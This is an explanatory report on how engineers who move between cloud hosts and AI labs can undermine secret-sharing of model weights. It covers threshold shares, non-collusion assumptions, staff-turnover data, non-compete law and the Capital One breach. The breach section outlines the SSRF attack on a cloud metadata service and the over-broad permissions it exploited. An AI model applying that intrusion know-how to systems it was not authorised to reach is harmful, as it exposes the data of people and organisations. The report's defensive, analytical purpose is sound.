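# Staff who move between cloud providers: retained access, knowledge and personal ties

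## Splitting a secret between hosts and what non-collusion assumes

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing data among several holders so that a large enough group can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing. It suits an organisation that has to keep valuable data on other companies' computers and does not want to trust any one of those companies completely. The weights of an AI model are data of this kind. They are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. Many AI developers keep their weights with hosts, organisations that run computers holding someone else's data or model. Some hosts are hyperscalers, the very large general cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe that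 mainly rent out AI chips.

If a developer splits its weights between two hosts, neither host can read them alone, and neither can an intruder who breaks into only one. Someone who can reach both hosts may be able to. Engineers who move from one cloud provider to another, or to an AI developer, may keep a working password, knowledge of how the old systems fit together, or friends who still work there. How much such people weaken a split secret depends on what the mathematics guarantees and what the developer must assume about the hosts.

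### Shares and thresholds

Suppose the owner of the secret number 37 wants to split it into two shares, one for each of two hosts. The owner works modulo 101, which means that counting runs from 0 to 100 and then starts again at 0. The owner draws a random number from that range, say 82, and gives it to the first host. The second host gets 56, the number that brings the total to 37, because 82 + 56 = 138 and 138 − 101 = 37.

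The first host learns nothing about the secret from its share, 82. If the secret were 5, the other share would be 24; if the secret were 90, the other share would be 8. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all remain equally likely. The same is true of the second host, which holds 56. Unlimited computing power would not help either host. Someone who sees both shares can recover the secret with one addition.

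In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) gave a more general form that lets the owner choose how many shares are enough to recover the secret. To let any two of three hosts recover 37, the owner draws a straight line that passes through 37 at position zero and has a random slope, say 45. The shares are the heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 82, 26 and 71 modulo 101. Two points determine a line, so any two hosts can calculate its height at zero, which is 37. A single point lies on 101 different lines, one for each possible secret. To require three shares, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line, and each further increase of one in the curve's degree requires one more share.

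If the owner splits a secret among *n* hosts using a curve of degree *t*, any *t* + 1 shares (the threshold) rebuild the secret, and any *t* shares reveal nothing about it. A higher threshold makes theft harder but loss more likely, because the owner also needs that many working hosts. With five hosts and a threshold of three, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the secret, and a thief with two shares learns nothing about it.

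Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Silent Guardians* that under the rule, one share in the common two-server arrangement must reveal nothing and two must reveal everything, so the scheme's privacy rests entirely on the two servers not pooling their shares. This is the non-collusion assumption. More generally, it assumes that no one ever brings together enough shares to reach the threshold. The schemes also assume that the model's owner is honest when making the shares, since the owner holds the whole secret then.

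### Splitting model weights

A weight is usually a fraction, so the owner has to convert it to a whole number before splitting it. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models across two servers, uses the standard method, which is to multiply the fraction by a power of two, round it, and do all further arithmetic modulo a larger power of two. Multiplying by 2<sup>16</sup>, for example, turns a weight of 0.0215 into 1,409. The owner then draws a random number between 0 and 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 as one share and subtracts it from 1,409, modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, to get the other. Doing this for every weight produces two files, each of which looks like noise. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default and uses the shares to hide the user's prompt, but the same arithmetic hides weights. Li and Zhang protect the model itself, though theirs is a decision tree, which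 is far simpler than a neural network. They suggest that its owner deploy it on AWS and Azure without telling either cloud that the other is involved.

Storing a large model in shares is much easier than running it in shares, which requires multi-party computation (joint calculation on hidden data). Each host can add shared numbers on its own, but to multiply two shared numbers the hosts must exchange messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of multiplications. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way needed about five minutes for each token, roughly a word or part of a word. Most tests stop at models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

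For a frontier model, then, the practical uses of splitting are storage and the protection of keys. The owner can encrypt the weights and split only the encryption key, the use Shamir had in mind. But this protects the model only while it is stored. If the owner rebuilds the key or the weights at one host to run the model there, the running copy's security depends on that host alone, however many others hold shares.

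### Why rival clouds are supposed not to conspire

Nothing in the arithmetic stops two hosts from adding their shares together, so papers that rely on non-collusion argue that the hosts will be unwilling or unable to do so. In an influential version of this argument, *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) held that collusion is often unlikely because it is infeasible or too costly, or because physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests prevent it. Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026) use that passage to support the two-server design of *P2RAG*, a system for searching private documents on behalf of a language model.

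Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MORSE*, give a business reason for clouds not to collude. If one cloud hands its share to a competitor, the competitor gains evidence of a data leak, which it could use to get the first cloud penalised under privacy law and then to take its customers. The competitor would run the same risk by handing over its share first, so each keeps its share to itself. *Pura* (2025), which describes a face-recognition system on two servers, calls collusion between different cloud providers "unrealistic". *Access Control for Information-Theoretically Secure Key-Document Stores* (2025) adds that hosts may be in different jurisdictions. For hospitals and banks, *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026) relies on reputation, because a conspirator can never be sure that its partner will not report it.

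It is plausible that large companies would not collude, but the argument rests on their incentives, which vary with the secret. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, judge that the damage to a cloud provider's reputation would probably exceed the value of the data it could steal from customers such as banks and hospitals. The weights of a leading AI model might be worth considerably more to a host, particularly one that builds competing models. The assumption also requires separate and independent operators, which Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, regard as hard to satisfy in many real deployments.

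The larger problem is that nearly all of this reasoning concerns companies. An engineer who copies a share of the secret loses no market share and bears little of the employer's loss of reputation. In Deng and colleagues' argument, the deterrent is that the second cloud learns of the leak and can profit from exposing it. An engineer who can read both shares has no partner who might report the leak. The law does threaten individuals as well as firms, and a host that fears a scandal has good reason to watch its own staff. The business argument therefore has some indirect force, but we can't judge from it how well that monitoring works.

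Kamara and colleagues made a separate argument that applies to individuals. They wrote that attackers who act independently may lack the capacity or the opportunity to compromise the same system, as when malware spreads through one network while a dedicated attacker works on another. Ming and colleagues restate this as a claim that such attackers may be unable to coordinate with each other. The difference matters for someone who used to administer one host and now administers another, because that person may have the opportunity at both and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

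### Collusion and common cause

A secret split between hosts can be exposed through collusion or through a common cause. In collusion, the organisations that hold the shares agree to combine them. With a common cause, a single event or person compromises several hosts without any agreement between them. Both expose the secret equally, but the remedies differ. Commercial rivalry discourages collusion but does little against a common cause, and may even create one where rivals recruit from the same pool of engineers.

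In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) define a system that distributes trust as one that keeps its guarantees as long as no more than a set number of *independent* corruptions occur. Ideally, breaking any one component should compromise at most one trust domain, meaning one separately controlled part of the system. They concede that absolute separation is very hard to achieve, so builders have to settle for an approximation. One of their examples involves no dishonest person. Few companies make secure processors, so several hosts may depend on the same type, and one flaw in it could expose all of those hosts.

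When one person can reach several pieces of a split secret, fewer people are needed to steal it. Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company whose cheques need three executives, each carrying a card with one piece of the signing key. An unfaithful executive needs at least two accomplices, but only one if he can also get at a colleague's card, even though the threshold is still three pieces. Shamir also noted that a departing executive's piece is deleted only when the executive has made it inaccessible even to himself, though the company can also issue new pieces of the same key. When cloud companies hold the pieces, a thief needs people or accounts with access to enough hosts, and the number of companies is only an upper limit on how many accomplices that takes.

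### Operator access and customer access

People reach data at a host through operator access or customer access. Operator access is the control that the host's staff have over the machines customers use. Customer access is the control that a customer's staff have over what that customer runs at the host.

Liu and colleagues describe two organisations that want to compute on their combined data without showing it to each other, and that rent machines in the same cloud datacenter, under separate accounts, to save time. The paper argues that this is not distributed trust, because one malicious employee of the cloud provider could look into the memory of both machines, despite the separate accounts, and defeat the whole protocol. Hardware that shields a customer's machine from the host limits this access but does not remove it. *SoK* (2025), a review of such shielded machines in public clouds,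 found that providers keep significant control over important components, including parts of the process customers use to check that the shielding is in place.

Liu and colleagues propose putting datacenters belonging to different companies side by side and joining them with short cables. Each company would run its own building, and the companies would share no computer or physical security staff. No employee could then see both memories, provided the staffs are separate in practice. But this condition covers only who works for each company on a given day. Two hosts can meet it even if some administrators at one were administrators at the other a month earlier. Whether those people still count as staff of only one host depends on what access, knowledge and personal ties they kept from the earlier job.

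Dauterman and colleagues give an example involving customer access. A developer offers users a backup service for their secret keys and splits each key among virtual machines (rented computers defined in software) at several cloud providers, so no provider can read a key. But the developer has administrative control over every machine, and an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can recover every user's key. Dauterman and colleagues call the developer a central point of attack. An insider with operator access at one host can ordinarily open only that host, whereas one person with customer access can open them all.

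Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about clouds in *Flock*. They accept different providers as distinct trust domains because each has its own datacenters and, above all, its own administrators. But an application provider that sets up the machines at all of them reduces the system to one trust domain. Their system, Flock, has each user's device set up the accounts and software at the clouds, so the application provider never controls them. This works well for a person protecting a private key. An AI developer splitting its weights gains less from it, because the "user" is then a company, and any employee who manages its accounts at every host is in the same position as the developer in the backup example.

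Giving control of the machines to different organisations does help. Dauterman and colleagues recommend this, preferably with different clouds and different hardware, but found it slow and expensive to arrange. Meta reported that bringing a new advertiser into its two-party measurement system initially took months. Some companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers don't divide control this way. They split each signing key among several secure devices but install and maintain all of the devices themselves, so customers have to trust that the company set them up honestly. A real division between organisations is feasible, though. In Divvi Up, a service for collecting usage statistics privately, the non-profit Internet Security Research Group runs one server and another organisation runs the other. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* says the service has run for more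 than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports. The service adds up statistics, which takes much less computation than running a language model.

Even when control is divided this way, staff who move from one host to another can re-create a link between them. They may retain access to their former employer's systems through a credential or permission that still works after they no longer need it. They may also retain knowledge of those systems, remembered or copied, that makes it easier to get in without a credential. Or they may have personal ties to people still working there, who can give them information, access or favours.

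## How many people move between hosts and AI labs

The best recent counts of movement between AI companies mostly cover the people who design and train models, with much less data on the people who run the machines. Both groups matter to a split secret, because a lab's researchers and engineers may have customer access and a host's operations staff have operator access.

### Researchers and engineers

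*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at 10 companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

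Zeki also compared how many people joined and left each company. At DeepMind, about 12 people joined for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two did in the third quarter of 2026. In an earlier analysis, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many new employees were still at each company after two years.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | People joining for each one leaving (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
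|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

A company that hires very fast can have a high ratio of joiners to leavers even if many people leave. The ratio and the growth rate together give a rough number of leavers. Suppose OpenAI began 2025 with 1,000 researchers and engineers and grew by 97% that year, its average rate. With 5.7 people joining for each one leaving, a net gain of 970 people means that about 206 would have left and 1,176 joined. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 72 leavers and 1,592 joiners. The true numbers for 2025 will differ if either company grew faster or slower than its average, but even the lab with the best ratio steadily loses people.

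New hires also matter, because they bring whatever access, knowledge and ties they kept from their last job. At the end of that hypothetical year, at least 1,520 of Anthropic's 2,520 researchers and engineers would have joined within the past year. Some would have come straight from university, but SignalFire named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main sources of staff for AI labs, and three of those five companies run hyperscalers. So a fast-growing lab is likely to employ many people who recently worked for a company that also acts as a host, though not necessarily in its cloud division.

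SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. The direction of these moves hardly matters for a split secret, because someone who has worked at both organisations connects them, whichever came first.

Engineers at the large technology companies seem to move less often. SignalFire (2026) put turnover among engineers at about 9% across 12 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, compared with about 13% for sales and design staff. It did not state the period, but these are probably yearly rates. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) followed groups of engineers over time at a wider range of technology companies. The share still with the same employer after four years fell from nearly 59% in 2015 to just over 52% in 2024, so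 even in this fairly stable workforce almost half leave within four years.

### The missing operations staff

All of these figures depend on what people publish about themselves, so Zeki may undercount the people in the jobs it tracks. SignalFire warns that LinkedIn profiles may contain errors or incomplete dates. Its study of retention at AI labs left out Elon Musk's xAI because the company was too new.

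The choice of which jobs to count is a bigger limitation here. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that AI labs give to many kinds of engineer. It excluded managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff. An engineer who administers a lab's computing clusters might be counted as a member of technical staff, but a datacenter technician or network administrator at a cloud provider probably wouldn't be counted at all. SignalFire counts infrastructure engineers as engineers in *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, but doesn't report on them separately. None of these counts shows how many people with operator access at one host go to work for another.

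That number could be small and still matter. If a host had 1,000 engineers with some operator access, 9% of them left each year, and one leaver in 20 joined a particular rival, four or five people would make that move every year, or about 18 over four years. The 1,000 and the one in 20 are invented, and the second figure is missing from the published data. But two large hosts that recruit from the same labour market for several years will almost certainly have some former staff in common. A developer that wants to treat its hosts as independent should start by assuming that they do.

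### Infrastructure executives who changed employers

News reports partly fill the gap by covering the executives whom Zeki leaves out. In 2024 CoreWeave recruited senior people from three larger cloud providers within a few months. Data Center Dynamics reported that Chen Goldberg became its head of engineering after eight years at Google, where she had most recently led work on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Chetan Kapoor, the new chief product officer, had run the AWS business that rents out specialised chips. The new finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, also came from Google Cloud.

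Sachin Jain's career bears most directly on a split secret. He led capacity planning at Google Cloud for four years, then spent less than a year at Oracle in charge of AI infrastructure and finding datacenters, before becoming chief operating officer at CoreWeave. That made three hosts in about two years. Suppose a developer had split a key among those three companies so that any two shares would rebuild it. Jain had held a senior infrastructure job at all three, even though they are separate companies that compete with one another. His seniority doesn't mean he could log in to customers' machines at any of them. An executive who plans capacity may know where the machines are and how many there are without having a junior administrator's permissions.

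AI labs also hire from each other. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported in April that three people who had worked on Stargate, OpenAI's programme to obtain hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of datacenter capacity, were moving to Meta. Peter Hoeschele had played a critical part in the programme, Shamez Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development, and Anuj Saharan was another leader in the computing organisation. *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Brent Mayo, who runs the building and delivery of OpenAI's datacenters, is a former xAI executive.

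Chris Malone's career shows how one person can come to know several organisations' infrastructure by being good at a specialised job. According to Oladimeji, he worked on datacenter infrastructure and computer hardware at Google for almost 12 years, then spent nearly five years at Meta as a distinguished engineer. He joined OpenAI in March 2025, became its head of datacenters, and left in August 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* noted that neither he nor OpenAI had given a reason for his departure or named his next employer. Neither report suggests that he did anything improper.

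Of Malone's three employers, Google is a host, Meta runs very large datacenters mainly for its own services, and OpenAI is both a customer and a builder. Oracle was one of OpenAI's partners when OpenAI announced Stargate, and TechRadar reported that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease whole facilities from others. The head of datacenters at a company like OpenAI probably learns a good deal about its suppliers without ever working for them, so a list of past employers can understate how many hosts that person knows.

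These cases show that the same people build and run infrastructure for competing companies, which seek them out for that experience. Hiring someone who has already built a large AI datacenter is much quicker than training someone to do it. The cases can't be used to estimate how common such moves are, because reporters write about vice presidents and not about the technicians who replace failed drives.

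### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

Employers can slow these moves with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from working for a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. They can also require a long notice period and pay the employee to stay at home during it. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a mixture of the two at London-based DeepMind. The lab was reportedly holding some AI researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months, during which they drew their normal salaries and had no active work.

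California, where Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, largely refuses to enforce noncompete clauses. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists, lists it among the US states with comprehensive bans. A contract that would delay a researcher in London for a year may therefore not delay a colleague in San Francisco at all.

Washington State, home of Amazon and Microsoft, has so far been friendlier to employers, and Amazon has repeatedly used the state's law against people leaving AWS for Google's cloud business. Amazon had sued at least five senior employees who left for Google since 2012, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished in June 2020. One was Daniel Powers, whom it sued in 2012. GeekWire reported that the judge barred Powers until March 2013 from helping to provide cloud services to Amazon customers about whom he had learned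 confidential information. But the judge refused to bar him from all work supporting Google's competing cloud business, a ban Amazon wanted to last 18 months.

Philip Moyer had been a general manager at Microsoft before he sold AWS services to banks and insurers, and in 2019 he accepted a job selling Google Cloud to healthcare companies. His Amazon contract barred him for 18 months from supporting any competing product if he had worked on Amazon's version or received confidential information about it. In *Amazon.com Inc v. Moyer* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found this unreasonable as written. Amazon said Moyer had received confidential information about almost all of AWS's plans, so the clause would have kept him out of every competing cloud company in the world.

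The court enforced a narrower version. Moyer could take the healthcare job but had to stay away from financial customers and from existing AWS customers in any industry. The judge accepted that some restriction was necessary even if Moyer never disclosed a secret, because what he knew could still influence his decisions at Google. Amazon did not claim that he had kept any documents, and the judge seriously doubted how much he remembered outside his own field. Amazon had records of files Moyer viewed in his last two months, but the court would not infer from them that he had gone beyond his normal work or could recall what he read.

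Amazon sued Brian Hall, a marketing executive, in May 2020 after he accepted a job at Google Cloud. According to Bloomberg, Amazon argued that he knew the entire confidential plan for AWS products in 2020 and 2021. Amazon also objected to Google's proposal that he write executives' speeches while the case continued. Hall replied that AWS's marketing chief, Ariel Kelman, had told him the noncompete clause was unenforceable. Kelman, who lived in California, had left for Oracle that January.

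These suits concerned sales and marketing, where a company fears losing customers, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an administrator who knows how the machines work. They may still have influenced engineers. One former Amazon engineer told Bloomberg that the risk of a lawsuit had made him reluctant to approach the big cloud companies, so he joined a smaller competitor. A Google employee said that Google had dropped a candidate from Amazon for the same reason. Non-competes may therefore fail to keep hosts separate. If a developer splits a secret between AWS and a smaller cloud provider, the threat of a lawsuit might push AWS staff towards the smaller provider.

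Companies have also enforced non-competes selectively. Employment lawyers told Bloomberg in 2020 that staff moved regularly between Amazon and Microsoft, and that the two companies generally hadn't tried to enforce non-competes against each other. Non-competes therefore seem to have done little to separate the staff of AWS and Azure, an obvious pair of hosts for a split secret.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) will void all non-competes in the state from June 30, 2027, including those that employees signed earlier. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 23, 2026. Employers have until October 1, 2027 to make reasonable efforts to notify current and former staff whose clauses would otherwise still be in effect. The act still allows confidentiality agreements, bans on using trade secrets, and clauses that forbid departing staff to recruit former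 colleagues.

Until the change, the older rules apply. An employer can enforce a non-compete only against someone who earns more than a set threshold. For employees in 2026, that threshold is $126,858.83, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries in *Non Compete Agreements*. Many cloud engineers earn more than that, while some datacenter technicians presumably earn less and can already change employers freely. Courts presume that any restriction longer than 18 months is unreasonable. If an employer lays someone off, it must pay that person's base salary, less any new earnings, for as long as it enforces the clause.

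### What a delay changes

A year away from the industry reduces the value of what a person knows. Amazon's complaint against Hall concerned product plans for two particular years, and such plans lose most of their value once the products are on sale. Operational details can also go out of date when a host replaces its software or rearranges its network. But a building's location, the layout of its power supply and the habits of the team that runs it may change little in 12 months. Malone left Google in about 2020, so his knowledge of its systems is probably much less current than his knowledge of OpenAI's.

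If a host forgets to cancel a leaver's access key, and the key has no expiry date, it will still open the same systems after a year of paid leave. The year gives the host more time to notice the mistake, but it also gives the leaver, or anyone who steals the key, more time to use it. A non-compete also doesn't stop someone from keeping in touch with former colleagues.

The clauses also apply only to moves to competitors. A cloud engineer who joins an AI developer may be going to a customer of the old employer, and a contract like Moyer's might not cover the new job if the work involves no competing product. But the engineer could gain customer access to the developer's accounts at several hosts while any forgotten credential at the old employer still works.

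## The Capital One breach by a former Amazon engineer

In July 2019 the FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, for copying data that the bank Capital One and other organisations kept on Amazon's computers. Court records show that she got in through a mistake some of Amazon's customers had made, which anyone on the internet could have found. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that many people at first suspected an insider attack using access that Thompson had secretly kept after leaving AWS.

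Thompson joined AWS in May 2015 and quit in 2016, according to Cassidy's *Clouded Judgment* (2023). She had been a systems engineer on the Simple Storage Service (S3), which businesses rent to store files. She began breaking into customers' accounts more than two years after leaving, according to the appeals court in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025). The earliest intrusion that prosecutors dated, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), was on March 5, 2019.

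### How the intrusion worked

A program on a rented server often has to read files that the customer stores elsewhere in the same cloud. Writing a permanent password into the program would be risky, so AWS lets the customer give the server a role, a named set of permissions. The program can then request temporary credentials with those permissions from an internal AWS service called the metadata service. In early 2019 this service answered ordinary requests from the server without requiring further proof of who had sent them.

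Capital One ran a web application firewall, software that filters requests to a website. The bank had misconfigured it, so an outsider could make it forward a request to the metadata service. Because the request then came from one of Capital One's own servers, the metadata service returned the firewall's credentials, which the firewall relayed to the outsider. This method is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

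The credentials were useful because Capital One had allowed the firewall's role to list and read the bank's stored files, which is far more access than a firewall needs. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), written by the FBI agent on the case, describes three commands in a file that Thompson had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One command obtained the firewall's credentials, another listed the names of more than 700 storage folders, and the last copied their contents. The commands still worked when Capital One tried them in July.

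Thompson wrote a script that scanned millions of AWS's public internet addresses for servers with this kind of weakness, rather than targeting Capital One specifically. According to Forrest and Sung, she collected the credentials of 200 or more organisations and copied data belonging to at least 30. The difference is probably partly due to permissions, since she could copy files only where the stolen role allowed it. The victims included a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group, a public research university and a company that sells security threat protection.

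Thompson took the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One alone, mostly from credit card applications. Martini gave an early count of about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Thompson also used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, which earned her about $10,000.

Capital One's deputy head of information security, Michael Fisk, testified that the company had 700 cybersecurity employees and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its logs for March 22 recorded the firewall's role listing the storage folders, which it did not normally do. But the bank discovered the theft only after July 17, when it received an email from Kat Valentine, a security consultant to whom Thompson had boasted online. If Thompson had kept quiet, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

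### What Thompson kept from Amazon

Nothing in the court records suggests that Thompson used a credential left over from her job. The intrusions that prosecutors described began with requests from the public internet, and she opened the storage with temporary credentials that AWS had issued to customers' servers in 2019. Withdrawing her accounts and permissions more thoroughly when she left in 2016 would not have prevented the thefts.

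An old Amazon password could in theory have helped her in some undiscovered way. But FBI specialists copied data from her computer, and a retained password would have given prosecutors an easier case. Judge Robert Lasnik noted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022) that courts had already decided that a former employee has no right to use a login the employer forgot to cancel. Prosecutors instead had to argue the harder point that someone can obtain credentials from a customer's own firewall without being authorised to use them.

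Thompson did not have operator access either. She needed customers' credentials, which she stole from many customers separately, and could do only what those credentials permitted, so her access was much closer to a customer's. AWS told Reuters reporter Mukherjee that she got in through a misconfigured web application, not the underlying cloud infrastructure, which fits the court records.

A personal tie may have played a small part in the case by prompting a warning to Capital One. In May 2019 an engineer at a conference for Amazon staff in Seattle passed a handwritten note to Eric Brandwine, a vice president in AWS's security team. It mentioned security credentials and gave an internet address that turned out to be Capital One's. The engineer told Brandwine only that someone else had supplied the note and wanted him to have it. AWS informed Capital One, which found nothing it considered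 worth pursuing.

Cassidy reports that Thompson's lawyers suggested at trial that she might have been behind the note, and that Lasnik called this "an unproven fact". If the lawyers were right, a former colleague may have passed on her warning at a closed meeting two months after she copied the data. There is no evidence that anyone at Amazon helped her get in.

### Whether inside knowledge mattered

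Retained knowledge is harder to rule out than a retained password, because using knowledge leaves no log entry. Thompson had worked on the service from which she later copied files, and presumably understood its commands and permissions well. It is hard to tell whether she learned anything at Amazon that a capable outsider could not have learned elsewhere.

Amazon spokesman Grant Milne said that the breach did not require insider knowledge, according to American Banker's *Capital One systems breached by Seattle woman, U.S. says*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since customers would worry about a host whose former engineers knew secret ways in. Thompson's lawyers took a similar position for a different reason. They argued that "anyone with a proxy scanner", a program that looks for machines that will relay requests, could have found and entered the servers, and that she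 had therefore done nothing worse than visit a public web page.

Lasnik called this the defence's most compelling argument, but he was interpreting a computer-crime law and made no finding about what Thompson had learned at Amazon. He also thought the argument could excuse, at most, finding and first entering the servers, but not using someone else's credentials.

The prosecutors' case did not rely on inside knowledge either. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, U.S. Attorney Nick Brown said Thompson had "exploited mistakes to steal valuable data". According to Cassidy, Brown was not convinced after the trial that the hack had been very complicated.

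Krebs on Security interviewed almost a dozen specialists outside the case, who had less at stake, and concluded that people in the field had understood Thompson's methods for years. A researcher had prominently demonstrated the attack in public in 2014. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack* reports that Scott Piper, a cloud security consultant, had told Amazon that its customers' information was at risk.

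The best evidence for the other view comes from Evan Johnson, who managed a security team at the internet company Cloudflare. He told Krebs on Security that running a service on AWS takes a lot of specialised knowledge, and that someone without it would not find SSRF attacks in any critical configuration guide. A year of work at AWS could have taught Thompson some of this quickly. But Johnson was describing what customers' engineers have to learn about how rented servers work, receive permissions and prove their identity to other AWS services, and many people who have never worked for Amazon know these things.

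Thompson's method also suggests that she relied on general knowledge. She scanned millions of addresses to find customers who had made the mistake, which she would not have needed to do if she had left Amazon with a list of them. Her old job may have made her faster or more confident, though no one can measure by how much, but an outsider with AWS experience could very probably have done the same using public information. The case is therefore weak evidence that leavers' knowledge endangers a host, even though news reports routinely introduced Thompson as a former Amazon employee.

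### Amazon's and Capital One's responsibility

When a secret is split between hosts, it matters whether the host or the customer was at fault in the breach, because a customer can repeat its own mistake wherever it rents servers, while a flaw in one host's design may not exist at another.

Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, blamed Capital One in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on August 13, 2019. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One*, Schmidt wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He said the attack succeeded because Capital One misconfigured its firewall, and that the company made it worse by setting permissions that were probably broader than it intended. He added that SSRF was only one of several ways an attacker who had got through the firewall might have reached the data.

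In October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Amazon's failure to secure its servers was an unfair business practice. They pointed out that Google had built mandatory protection against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft had done so in 2017. They wrote that Amazon had known of the danger since at least mid-2018, and probably since the demonstration in 2014. AWS called their letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians".

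The two accounts are largely compatible. The security company Wiz traces the breach to two main causes, the firewall's vulnerability to SSRF and its excessive permissions, both of which Capital One could have corrected. At the trial, Fisk accepted that the firewall installation was misconfigured. But a metadata service that required more than a plain request would probably have stopped Thompson's script, though a more determined attacker might have tried something else. Johnson had said that AWS could add such a check, as Google had, though it might break customers' existing software.

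AWS introduced a stricter version of its metadata service, IMDSv2, in November 2019. Under IMDSv2, a program must obtain a session token and present it before the service returns credentials, which is much harder to do through a firewall that merely forwards requests. AWS kept the older version available so existing software kept working, but customers who did nothing did not get the full protection.

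Capital One bore most of the financial consequences. The US Treasury Department fined the bank $80 million for failing to protect the data, AP (2022) reported, and the bank agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reports that a federal court in Virginia rejected most of Amazon's and Capital One's arguments for dismissing a consumer class action.

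### Conviction and sentence

On June 17, 2022, a jury in Seattle convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six computer crimes. It acquitted her of identity theft and of possessing unauthorised access devices. That October Lasnik sentenced her to time served (about 100 days) and five years of probation. The range under the federal sentencing guidelines was 168 to 210 months in prison, and prosecutors had asked for 84. Lasnik gave considerable weight to her mental health, her history of trauma and the dangers that a transgender woman might face in prison.

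The government appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals set the sentence aside by two votes to one. Judge Danielle Forrest, writing for the majority, held that Lasnik had been clearly wrong to find that Thompson did nothing "bad" before her arrest. The majority also held that he had given too little weight to deterring others, which matters particularly in fraud because people usually plan it. Judge Jennifer Sung dissented, arguing that the trial judge was entitled to choose the sentence even if the appeals court would have chosen differently.

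In November 2025 Lasnik again imposed time served, this time with five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement. He kept the $40.7 million restitution order. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he acknowledged the appeals court's view that probation alone did not deter others enough, but concluded that other factors outweighed deterrence in a "unique case".

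A developer that splits a secret relies partly on criminal law to deter individual engineers, and Thompson's case makes that deterrent look uncertain. At the first sentencing, Lasnik agreed that someone might weigh 100 days in custody against a couple of hundred million dollars and take the chance. But he was lenient partly because Thompson had not sold the data, so a thief who sold a company's model weights could expect harsher treatment. Thompson's punishment also went beyond the time she served. Court documents say the repayment order will leave her living from pay cheque to pay cheque until she retires.

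### The same mistake at two hosts

The organisations whose data Thompson stole all rented from AWS, so the case contains no example of a customer exposed at two hosts. But the same method could work against a secret split between two hosts if the customer made the same mistake at both.

Suppose an AI developer divides its weights into two shares and stores one on AWS and the other at a second cloud provider. If a thief runs a scan like Thompson's and finds only the AWS server, they learn nothing about the model, however badly the developer configured AWS.

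If the developer's engineers save time by using the same firewall settings and the same broad permissions at both hosts, someone who scans the public addresses of both could find the two servers and copy both shares. The common cause would be the developer's own configuration. Neither host would have colluded or made an error, and the thief need never have worked for either.

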